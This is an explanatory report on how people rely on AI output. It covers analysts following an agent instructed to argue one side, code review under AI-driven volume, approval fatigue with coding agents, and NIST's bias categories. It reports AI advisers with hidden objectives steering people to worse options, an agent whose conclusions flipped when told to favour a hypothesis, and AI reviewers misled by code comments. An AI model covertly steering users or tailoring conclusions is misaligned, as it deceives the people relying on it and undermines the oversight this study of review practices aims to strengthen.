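The participants' behaviour may have been reasonable. Both options were defensible, the agent gave honest arguments, and the participants knew the statistical methods but were new to agriculture. When two options are about equally good, accepting a sound suggestion saves time and does no obvious harm. People adopt their colleagues' suggestions this way too, and often repeat the arguments later as their own.

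The agent also seems to have helped participants avoid serious mistakes. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. This comparison was not randomised, because the coin flips decided which side the agent took, not who had an agent. The people who worked without it may have been less skilled or less motivated. But if the agent caused even half of the difference, making analysts work alone would protect their independence but lead to many more serious errors.

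Other results look more like deference. KIberblick reports that on 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and on 77% of decisions it stated its preference before the participant took a position.

The coin flip made a large difference, as most participants ended up on whichever side the agent argued for. Someone who weighs the case for each option should usually reach the same answer whichever case they hear first. Some participants may have found the agent's arguments convincing, but few can have compared them carefully with equally good arguments for the alternative.

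The trial can't show whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they deferred to it, and Herdağdelen and colleagues leave the question open. Another trial could give one group only the agent's preference and another group only its reasons. If the preference alone influenced people nearly as much as the reasons did, deference would be the better explanation.

The distinction matters less to the cooperative's board. An analyst who accepts a defensible measure has done little wrong, but if the other measure would reverse the recommendation and the analyst doesn't say so, the board won't know it has a choice to make.

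People can also follow an agent's preference for a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, which multiplied the odds that people preferred it by roughly five to eight. At least three-quarters of participants still called these advisers helpful, so users' satisfaction is poor evidence that an agent's preferences are harmless.

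Expertise may help more with errors than with preferences, because scrutiny can expose an invalid solution but a defensible choice contains no mistake to find. In the farm trial, research experience, education and self-rated expertise did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to IT之家, although a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate difference. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals took a data-science hiring test with the same agentic tool. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often accepted completing less of the test so they could break the task into parts and scrutinise the output.

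### Limits of the trial

The 86% figure probably overstates the influence of an ordinary agent, because this one was instructed to argue for a side. An ordinary agent might present both options or mention its preference only in passing.

The trial also used a single task with synthetic data, and no real farm depended on the result. Analysts whose reputations were at stake might have asked more questions, and people who knew agriculture might have had firmer views about how to measure a harvest. Almost a third of the participants had two years or less of experience in data analysis. But analysts often work on unfamiliar subjects, and many face more time pressure than these participants did.

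Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Researchers register plans to show that they did not choose their analysis to suit the results. The 72-point effect is much too large for late registration to explain, but the late registration is a reason for more caution about the borderline results, such as the 17-point effect on the recommendation.

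### When several approvals come from one model

Herdağdelen and colleagues also ran the agent without telling it which options to favour. It still showed preferences, choosing the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. Five two-way decisions have 32 possible combinations, so an agent choosing at random would pick any particular one about 3% of the time.

If many teams use the same model, its preferences can create a false consensus. Suppose experts working alone would split evenly between yield per hectare and yield per dollar. Several teams then evaluate similar services with an agent that favours yield per hectare, and each team follows it 86% of the time. The table shows how often all the teams would choose the same measure.

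| Number of teams | All agree when working alone | All agree when using the same agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 76% |
| 3 | 25% | 64% |
| 5 | 6% | 47% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 22% |

In this example, experts have no overall preference, but someone who read five matching reports would naturally conclude that they prefer yield per hectare. The reports mostly repeat the model's preference. Even if teams followed the agent only 70% of the time, all five would agree in 17% of cases, nearly three times as often as if they worked without it.

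The same thing can happen within one organisation. An analyst uses a model to produce a study, a colleague uses the same model to review it, and a manager reads the model's summary before signing. Three people have now approved the study, but one model's preferences may have shaped all their judgments. A reviewer who looks only for mistakes won't notice a defensible choice that reflects the model's preferences. If the reviewer asks the model about that choice, it will probably endorse the option it usually picks. IT之家 reports that the researchers had the same concern about AI safety reviews.

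However, a single model can produce different kinds of analysis. Alizadeh and colleagues ran two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 20 times each on the immigration question. Codex's methods were about as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many versions of the analysis as Codex. Both agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones.

These results can be reconciled with the farm trial. Claude Code tried an average of 53 versions per run on the immigration question, whereas the farm task required a single recommendation. An agent can explore many methods and still tend to pick the same one when it has to choose. Its analyses can also vary overall but be nearly uniform on a particular decision. In the immigration study, 95% of Codex's runs used ordinary least squares, a standard form of regression, and almost none used logistic regression,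 a common alternative. Claude Code used each method in 70% of its runs.

Using a second developer's model for review would therefore add some variety, but the two models may still share preferences. When Alizadeh and colleagues looked at a combined measure of support for social policy, both agents' estimates differed from the human teams' in the same direction, probably because both agents tended to build the measure from a more uniform set of survey questions than the human teams did.

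The study also found that telling Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis raised the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported from 10% to 90%, although its estimates barely changed. Rerunning the code would not reveal this problem, so a reviewer has to check how the agent got from the numbers to the conclusion, preferably against a rule set in advance. The board's target of 3–4% was such a rule, which may be why the agent had less direct influence on the recommendation than on the analysis.

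### What makes a review independent

When a decision has no wrong answer, a better test of a reviewer's independence is whether they would have made the same choice if the agent had favoured the other option. Comparing their errors with the agent's can't work, because there are no errors to compare. If the reviewer would have followed the agent either way, their approval adds little support beyond the agent's own preference.

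To pass this test, a reviewer should start with the question and the data and choose the main measures and methods before reading the report or consulting the model that helped write it. Someone who reads the report first will encounter the agent's arguments in the analyst's words, even if they never use the agent. The reviewer also needs enough time to do the work and enough authority to change the result.

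Just reading an agent's steps is a weaker check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), several participants accepted wrong results from a computer-using agent because its process seemed reasonable. If reviewers can miss a wrong answer because the process looks plausible, they are even less likely to notice a defensible choice that they would have made differently.

Reviewing every decision this way would take too much work, but an analyst can often find the decisions that matter. The four two-way decisions in the farm trial allow 16 different analyses, and an agent can write the code for all of them. If 15 of the 16 meet the board's target, the choice of method hardly matters. If only eight do, and they are the eight that use yield per hectare, the recommendation depends on that measure, and the board should choose which measure to use. The count is not a probability,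 because some combinations may make more sense than others. Someone also has to check that the agent has not left out an important alternative.

### Proposed remedies and one test

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should give the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. The second idea resembles the first-answer rule that did not help in the heart-sound trial. The farm trial's results are a little more encouraging. Participants who had taken a side kept it 40% of the time when the agent disagreed, whereas only 14% of all analytical decisions went against the agent. But nobody had assigned those participants to take a side first, so they may have had stronger opinions.

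Turner proposes a file of standing instructions telling the agent to point out each judgment call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. The file would take little effort to try, though the agent may miss some of its judgment calls.

The closest test of these ideas is in *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Usman and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 48 novice analysts worked on two questions: whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, and what helps capuchin monkeys win fights. For one question, they saw only the AI-generated analysis with the highest or lowest result out of nine defensible ones. For the other, they saw three or all nine analyses side by side, with the choices behind each.

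The researchers measured how far people moved towards an extreme result by the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (displayed result − first estimate).

A score of 0 means a person ignored the result, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Someone who expected an effect of 0, saw a result of 4 and settled on 3 would score 0.75. Showing the alternatives lowered the score by 0.28 on average, and a drop of that size would move this person's estimate from 3 to about 1.9. Participants' final estimates also tended to be closer to the middle of the nine results.

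However, participants spent over two minutes longer on the results and found the task harder when they saw alternative analyses. Seeing nine analyses instead of three may have helped a little more, but the difference was uncertain. Few participants would have found the alternatives themselves. When asked what they would do next, only six of the 48 suggested a specific change to the variables or the statistical model.

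The nine results in the display ranged from negative to positive, which should have made participants much less sure of the answer, but the range of values they considered plausible barely widened. Some may have treated the median result as correct, although the median of several defensible analyses isn't necessarily the best.

This remedy may work less well in ordinary use. In the experiment, human experts worked out the alternative analyses in advance, but in practice the agent would probably have to find them, and it might leave out the ones it seldom uses. The single result was also deliberately extreme, so there was more for the alternatives to correct. The AI did not argue for any of the analyses, so it is unclear how well the display would work if the agent recommended one.

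## Programmers reviewing code written by AI

Programmers should be better placed than most people to catch an AI's mistakes, because they can usually run a piece of code and see whether it works, whereas an analyst's choice of measure may have no right answer. But coding agents write changes faster than people can read them, so a company that uses agents heavily has to decide which changes nobody will read closely.

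Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, which contains a description and shows the lines they want to add or remove. Colleagues comment on it, ask for corrections or approve it, and someone then merges it into the shared code. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. If a merged change causes trouble, the team can revert it by making another change that undoes it.

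### What each check can catch

Tests catch the faults that somebody thought to test for. They can show that a change has broken the login page, but they may not show that it solves the wrong problem. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that open-source maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark's tests. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, many of the rejected changes did not fix the problem. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so current agents would probably do better, but that would not make the tests more thorough.

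Reviewers can catch some of what tests miss. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 open-source pull requests, each containing a bug that people had found and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and the other half were found afterwards. The best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments for 79.6% of the bugs caught before the merge and 64.2% of those found later.

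In the paper's benchmark, humans alone caught 50% of bugs, the best agent caught 71.9% and the two together caught 82.1%. The 50% largely reflects how the researchers built the benchmark, with 500 bugs of each kind, so it does not fairly measure human reviewers. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has found and does not count false alarms. Opus 5 made about six comments per pull request, and a programmer has to read each one.

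The better argument for using both human and AI reviewers is that they miss different things. Human reviewers were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while AI reviewers found severe bugs more reliably. The AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that could not be found from the changed lines alone. Their performance fell by up to 25.5% on private code from one large company, where such bugs were more common.

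The AI reviewers could also be misled by descriptions of what code was meant to do. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the pull request's description both stated the intended behavior. An agent that misunderstands its task could mislead an AI reviewer in the same way. Running the code would give the reviewer separate evidence, but the AI reviewers spent only about 8% of their steps doing so.

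### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured by merged pull requests, within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Their output had roughly doubled by the tenth month after the order. The researchers attribute at least a 1.5-fold increase to AI and cannot tell how much of the rest it caused.

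| | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human reviewer's comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The company had also grown, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now handled about 310. About 65 of those 310 had a human comment, up from 39 of the original 100, so reviewers were doing more detailed work in total. But about 99 had no human review, up from 11. The typical pull request had grown too, from 35 changed lines to 61.

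Each reviewer's load doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers with twice the load probably read each change less closely, although a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, and an automated reviewer may already have made the obvious comments.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its GitHub data got no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, human review rates were typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. For people running fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%. Weighting the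 data by contributor removed the 8-point gap, so the gap may have more to do with which contributors use AI than with how reviewers treat AI-written code.

Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human-written ones. Yet *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that AI-assisted changes from people with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than changes from core members. The studies looked at different people, but the contrast is another reason not to infer how much programmers rely on AI-written code from how much they say they trust it.

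### What reverts miss

Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly at He and colleagues' company. That seems to suggest that the reviews it gave up had not been catching much. But a team reverts a change only if it is faulty, someone notices, and undoing it is easier than repairing it. The share of changes reverted is therefore

share faulty × share of faults noticed × share of those undone.

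Suppose 5% of changes are faulty, people notice 40% of the faults and they undo half of those. The team then reverts 1% of its changes. If the share of faulty changes rises to 8% but people notice only 25% of the faults and still undo half of those, the team still reverts 1%. Less review could produce this result, because people who have not read the code are less likely to recognise its faults.

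Many teams repair a fault instead of undoing the change, and He and colleagues' figures on repairs are harder to interpret. In their model, bug-fix pull requests per developer grow 2.6-fold at April 2026 levels of AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The extra fixes might address old bugs that developers finally had time for, or new ones that AI had introduced. The researchers had no issue-tracker data to settle this, but they checked what the same developer submitted in the week after a change. Fixes were 5.3 percentage points more common after AI-written changes than after other changes, but new features were also 4.8 points more common, so developers who used AI seem to have been busier in general.

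He and colleagues reasonably conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, and they acknowledge that counting reverts can miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. A security hole may go unnoticed for years. Even if the share of faulty changes stayed the same, tripling the number of changes would triple the number of faulty ones.

### Approving each step or watching for trouble

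Programmers also supervise agents as the agents work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, which at the time required users to approve each action by default. New users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used Claude Code for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users.

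Anthropic favours the explanation that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. Another explanation is that they grow complacent and stop checking because nothing has gone wrong so far. The rise in interruptions supports the first explanation, since people who had stopped paying attention would probably interrupt less.

It is not strong support, however. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, but another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures are also averages, so the people who approve everything may not be the ones who interrupt. Above all, the figures leave out errors that users never noticed.

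Later evidence makes the complacency reading more plausible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that manual review can become habitual. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of complacency, because attentive users would also approve nearly every command if nearly all were harmless. A test described by Hyrax, a software vendor, is more informative. Testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

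The decline looks like fatigue, but the testers missed five of six dangerous commands even when fresh. Perhaps a single command is hard to judge out of context. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they may still be paying attention to the overall direction of the work. Anthropic used its data to justify making automatic approval the default, which gives it an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

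Both readings could be partly right if people ignore individual commands but still judge plans and results. That is sensible if a bad command is easy to undo. In an earlier study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 in its sample of nearly a million. It also cautioned that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before release.

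### Whether agents weaken their overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more than a person can follow and ask for approval so often that users stop thinking about it. Users also write less code themselves, so they lose track of how the code works and, over time, lose some of the skill they need to judge it. They rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code which passes its tests is correct. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce whatever tired people accept, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

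The early steps of this argument are the best supported. The silent approvals in He and colleagues' study and the testers' falling catch rate both fit them. The evidence for lost skill is weaker, as it was for doctors, and some of it comes from self-reports or other activities such as essay writing. Mitchell and colleagues warn of the training loop but do not show that it has happened.

One could argue that nobody should try to read everything. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) points out that if a human must read every line, agents can produce no more than humans can read. Fatigue does not affect tests, and reviewers who skip routine changes have more attention for dangerous ones. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and their remedies include automated checks, reviewing related actions in batches and planting known errors to see whether people catch them. But they think better tools will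 fail unless employers also provide breaks, rotate staff and drop targets that reward volume. The target for merged pull requests at He and colleagues' company rewards volume in this way.

The best evidence for selective review comes from *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes RADAR, a system that decides which code changes can skip human review. RADAR excludes sensitive code, estimates the risk that a change will cause an incident, and has a language model read most of the remaining changes. Recurring kinds of AI-written change qualify only after 60 days with no incidents and few reverts. By default, RADAR considers only the 5% of human-written changes with the lowest estimated risk.

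RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Some of the changes it did not merge may never have gone into use, which would make these rates misleadingly low. But even if all the reverts among reviewed changes came from those RADAR merged, the merged changes would have been reverted at about 54% of the rate of other changes.

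These results show that Meta can identify low-risk changes, but not that automated review is as good as human review, because RADAR selected changes that would probably have been safer anyway. Meta could compare the two by randomly sending some eligible changes to human reviewers and counting the faults they find. The paper also does not show that reviewers spent the time they saved on riskier changes. Review spreads knowledge of the code as well, and Adams and colleagues note that the balance between efficiency and shared knowledge may get worse as automation expands.

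### Deciding which changes to review

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing it as agents prove reliable. A team can turn this into a rule by asking four questions about each change:

- Can the team undo it, and how quickly?
- How many people or systems could it affect?
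- How much of the changed behaviour do the tests cover?
- How familiar is the task, judged by the agent's record on similar work in this codebase?

Familiarity and test coverage determine *q*, the chance that a change still contains a fault after testing. Reach and reversibility determine *H*, the harm such a fault would do, measured here in hours of work. If a reviewer catches a share *d* of the remaining faults and needs *c* hours, review is worthwhile when

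*q* × *d* × *H* > *c*.

This is the earlier review formula with harm and reviewers' time added, and it assumes that reviewers rarely spoil good code.

In an invented example, 4% of familiar changes and 10% of unfamiliar ones contain a fault. Good tests catch 75% of faults and poor tests catch 25%. Reviewers catch half of the faults that the tests miss.

| Change | Task and tests | *q* | Reach and reversibility | *H* (hours) | Hours saved by review | Hours spent on review |
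|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New layout for an internal page | Familiar, good tests | 1% | Few people, easy to undo | 4 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| New tool for one team | Unfamiliar, poor tests | 7.5% | Few people, easy to undo | 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| New discount rule for an online shop | Unfamiliar, good tests | 2.5% | All customers, requires refunds | 200 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Script that deletes old customer records | Familiar, poor tests | 3% | Many customers, permanent | 2,000 | 30 | 1 |

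Reviewing the deletion script matters far more, even though the new tool is the most likely to be faulty. If the company makes 50 layout changes for every deletion script, skipping review of the layout changes saves reviewers 12.5 hours and causes about one extra hour of harm.

Making a change safer may take less time than reviewing it. If the script first moved the records to an archive for 30 days, the harm from a fault might fall from 2,000 hours to 40. Review would then save only 0.6 hours, less time than it takes. Releasing the discount rule to 1% of customers first would similarly limit how many people a fault could affect, and both protections work even when reviewers are tired.

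The team should estimate the formula's inputs carefully. If the same agent wrote the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding, so the team should not count those tests as good coverage. An agent's record on one kind of task is also weak evidence of how it will do on another, as OpenAI's results for monitoring and serving code showed. Large changes probably lower *d*, so authors should split them up where they can. Because *q* and *H* are rough guesses, a team should have someone review any change that is both permanent and far-reaching, even if the formula supports skipping the review.

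The team can check its guesses by having people review a random sample of the changes it would normally skip. If they review 200 and find no faults, probably fewer than 1.5% of the skipped changes have faults that reviewers can detect. If reviewers catch only half of all faults, up to 3% of the skipped changes could be faulty. Even at that rate, the team could keep skipping review of the layout changes.

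## How NIST treats human, systemic and computational bias

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and technical standards. Its main guidance on supervising AI systems is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which is for organisations of any size, in any industry, that build or use AI. The framework is voluntary, and organisations can choose which parts to apply.

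The framework takes its account of bias from an earlier NIST report, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Special Publication 1270). In it, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) argued that efforts to remove bias from AI had concentrated on data and algorithms and overlooked the people and institutions around them. This matters for reliance because an organisation that tests only its model will not learn how its staff use the output.

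### Three kinds of bias

To a statistician, a result is biased if it is wrong in a consistent direction. Unlike random errors, these errors don't tend to cancel out over many cases. Schwartz and colleagues consider this definition too narrow for AI and divide bias into human, systemic and computational kinds.

Systemic bias comes from the rules, practices and history of institutions, which can favour some social groups and disadvantage others. It doesn't require prejudice, since most people may just be following existing rules. For example, a public service available only through a website may shut out some people with disabilities.

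Computational and statistical bias is systematic error from data, sampling, measurement or algorithms. It often arises because the data used to build a system do not represent the people the system is used on. Schwartz and colleagues also include concept drift, a change over time in the relationship a model has learned.

Human cognitive bias is systematic error in how people perceive, interpret and act on information, including AI output. NIST's announcement of the 2022 report gives the example of authorities letting a person's neighbourhood influence whether they consider them a suspect. Schwartz and colleagues list more than twenty human biases, several of which can affect how people use an AI's answers. The examples in this table are invented.

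| Bias | Example |
|---|---|
| Automation complacency | A loan officer accepts a risk score because it seems more objective than personal judgment |
| Anchoring | A teacher's mark stays close to the one the AI suggested |
| Confirmation bias | A doctor looks only for evidence that fits the diagnosis the AI has just endorsed |
| Selective adherence | A manager follows the AI's advice mainly when it matches a stereotype |
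| Loss of situational awareness | An operator who has left the work to a machine is not ready to take over when it fails |
| Mode confusion | A programmer thinks an agent will ask before deleting files, but it is set to act automatically |

Automation complacency overlaps with automation bias. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that experts may fall into it when they use an AI to relieve some of the pressure of making difficult subjective judgments. These experts may also unknowingly use the AI's apparent objectivity to hide their own biases.

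Selective adherence can produce unequal results even when the AI treats everyone alike. Suppose an AI wrongly rejects 10% of the qualified applicants in each of two groups. A manager reviews the rejections and reverses 80% of the mistakes in one group but only 20% in the other. The final rates of wrongful rejection are 2% and 8%, though a test of the AI alone would show no difference between the groups.

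Schwartz and colleagues warn that making people aware of such biases does not ensure that they can control them, though awareness may still help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that people took on less of an AI's bias after a warning. In one of its experiments, 93% of participants who had been told about errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 82% of the others. Warnings can also make people reject good advice, as they did in the experiment with city photographs, so an organisation should check the effects of its own warnings.

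### Why better data is not enough

Schwartz and colleagues call work on data and algorithms vital, but they object to stopping there and give several examples of problems that such work would not solve.

In one field test, an online advertisement for careers in science and technology was meant to reach women as well as men, but over 20% more men than women saw it. Women make more household purchasing decisions, so other advertisers pay more to reach them, and an algorithm that minimised costs showed the advertisement to more men. Someone who inspected the code would have found only an instruction to save money. Balanced training data would not have changed what it cost to reach each group.

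Software that infers gender from faces compares facial measurements, but the measured differences between men and women vary with age and ethnic group. According to Schwartz and colleagues, such software often misclassifies young boys as female, and it misclassifies women as male more often as they age. A more representative set of photographs would help, but the measurements would still be more informative for some people than for others.

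Data also can't determine what counts as fair. Schwartz and colleagues point out that some mathematical definitions of fairness conflict except in special cases. In an invented example, a bank gives each loan applicant a high score, meaning an 80% chance of repaying, or a low score, meaning a 20% chance. The scores are perfectly calibrated within each of two groups of applicants, and the bank lends only to people with high scores.

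| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a high score | 70 | 30 |
| Applicants with a low score | 30 | 70 |
| Applicants who would repay | 62 | 38 |
| Of those, applicants with a high score | 56 (90%) | 24 (63%) |

A score means the same thing in both groups, which is one reasonable standard of fairness. But someone in group B who would repay a loan is much less likely to get one than someone in group A who would, which violates another reasonable standard. If the bank lowered the threshold for group B to close the gap, it would treat people with the same chance of repaying differently. The bank can meet both standards if both groups repay at the same rate or if it can predict perfectly who will repay. Otherwise someone has to choose between them, even with more data of the same kind.

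Group B's lower repayment rate may have a systemic cause. If lenders have long charged its members higher interest, more of them will have defaulted, and an accurate model will predict a higher risk of default for the group.

### The same wrong mark from a colleague and an AI

The clearest way to isolate human bias in the use of AI is to keep the output the same and change only what people believe about its source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, did this with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw one piece of student work in their own subject, with a list labelling each of its five answers correct or incorrect. The work already had a mark of 5 out of 10, and the teacher had to decide what mark it deserved.

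The suggested mark was always wrong. For some teachers, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the others, only one answer was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers also chose at random whether to tell each teacher that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI. They then measured the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one, which they call the grading fairness gap.

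| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Error in the suggestion | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 3 points | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 3 points | 1.94 points | 1.82 points |

When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label widened the gap by 22%, after adjusting for differences between teachers such as age, education and county. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. The adjusted difference is 0.30 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.50, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

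The label made no significant difference for lenient marks, and a combined analysis found that its effect depended on whether the mark was harsh or lenient. But the estimate for lenient marks was imprecise. Its interval of −0.63 to 0.41 includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, so the experiment does not establish that teachers judge lenient marks from an AI and a colleague alike.

The label also explains only a small part of the poor marking. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points from the fair mark. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the mark still ended up 1.4 points away in the harsh version and 1.9 in the lenient one, although the list practically gave them the answer. Much of this error looks like anchoring, which would also affect the review of a person's work. Some teachers may also have disagreed that the fair mark was exactly 8 or 2, but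 the results were similar when the researchers moved it by a point.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. Their evidence is weak, because teachers rated the source only after they had chosen a mark. They also report that teachers thought the AI less able than a colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the AI label raised perceived ability in the harsh version.

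The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or rated their own technological literacy highly. The differences between these teachers and the rest were uncertain, but a school has no reason from these results to assume that the staff most comfortable with technology will be its best reviewers.

An audit that compared only the suggested marks with the fair ones would find the same three-point error in all four versions. It would not show that teachers corrected some of those errors more than others, and that the label on a mark affected the student's final mark. To detect this, a school would have to audit the marks teachers enter after seeing the suggestion.

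The experiment is limited because each teacher marked only one exercise, no real student's grade depended on it, and the list of right and wrong answers made the task easier than ordinary marking. When marking essays, teachers might defer more to an AI because they are less sure of the answer, or defer less because they think essays call for human judgment. Goulas and colleagues overlook earlier trials, such as the one with radiologists reading mammograms, when they call their study the first experimental evidence on experts' ability to oversee and correct an algorithm.

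### An exam in which all three biases meet

The three kinds of bias can add to one another. Suppose a school district uses an AI to mark an exam that decides who may take advanced courses. Of the students who deserve a place, 400 take the exam in their second language and 400 in their first.

The developer trained the AI mostly on the work of native speakers, so it fails 20% of the second-language students who deserve to pass, but only 5% of the native speakers who do. This is computational and statistical bias. Teachers check every mark but trust the AI too much and correct only half of its mistakes, which is human cognitive bias. Families can then appeal, but only in writing and in the official language. Every appeal succeeds, but families appeal for 60% of the wrongly failed native speakers and only 20% of the wrongly failed second-language students. The appeal rule is a source of systemic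 bias, although nobody intended it to exclude anyone.

| Deserving students | Second-language | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 400 | 400 |
| Failed by the AI | 80 | 20 |
| Still failed after a teacher's check | 40 | 10 |
| Still excluded after appeals | 32 | 4 |

An audit of the AI would show that it wrongly fails second-language students four times as often as native speakers. By the end of the process, the ratio is eight to one. The teachers are equally careless with both groups, but the AI makes more mistakes about second-language students, so more of them lose a place through the teachers' carelessness. The next table shows the effect of different remedies.

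| Remedy | Second-language students excluded | Native speakers excluded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 4 |
| Retrain the AI so that it fails 5% of each group | 8 | 4 |
| Get teachers to correct 80% of the mistakes | 13 | 2 |
| Make appeals equally easy, so that 60% of each group appeal | 16 | 4 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

Retraining the AI is the best single remedy for second-language students in this example. The retrained AI would pass an audit because its error rate would be the same for both groups. But second-language students would still be excluded twice as often, and the audit would give the district no reason to look at its appeal form.

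### What the framework asks organisations to do

The AI RMF groups its recommendations under four functions. Organisations should govern AI by setting policies and responsibilities, map the context in which they use a system, measure its risks and manage them. Seven provisions are most relevant to reliance.

| Provision | What an organisation should do |
|---|---|
| MAP 2.2 | Document the system's knowledge limits and how people may use and oversee its output |
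| MAP 3.4 | Define, assess and document how operators become proficient with the system |
| MAP 3.5 | Define, assess and document how people oversee it |
| MEASURE 1.3 | Involve independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers, in regular assessments |
| MEASURE 2.4 | Monitor how the system and its components behave in use |
| MEASURE 2.5 | Demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable, and document how far the results apply beyond the conditions of its development |
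| MANAGE 2.4 | Have the means to override or switch off a system that does not perform as intended, and make clear who is responsible for doing so |

The provisions on documenting limits would have helped hospitals that bought the first Epic Sepsis Model. MAP 2.2 and MEASURE 2.5 call for much of what a reliability map contains, such as the patients and sites used to test a system. Under MAP 2.2, the documentation must also help people make decisions. A single accuracy figure in a supplier's brochure would probably be inadequate, since it doesn't help a nurse decide which alerts to doubt.

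MAP 3.4 concerns whether operators understand how well the system performs. A certificate is weak evidence that they do. The trained doctors in Pakistan still did worse when ChatGPT gave them flawed advice, and the Greek teachers who felt most confident with technology were not clearly better at resisting a harsh mark from an AI. An organisation would learn more by testing operators on cases with known answers.

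MEASURE 1.3 sets a low bar for independence. A colleague from another department would qualify as an assessor, even if they relied on the same model for the assessment. An organisation should therefore ask what evidence and tools the assessor uses, as well as whom they work for.

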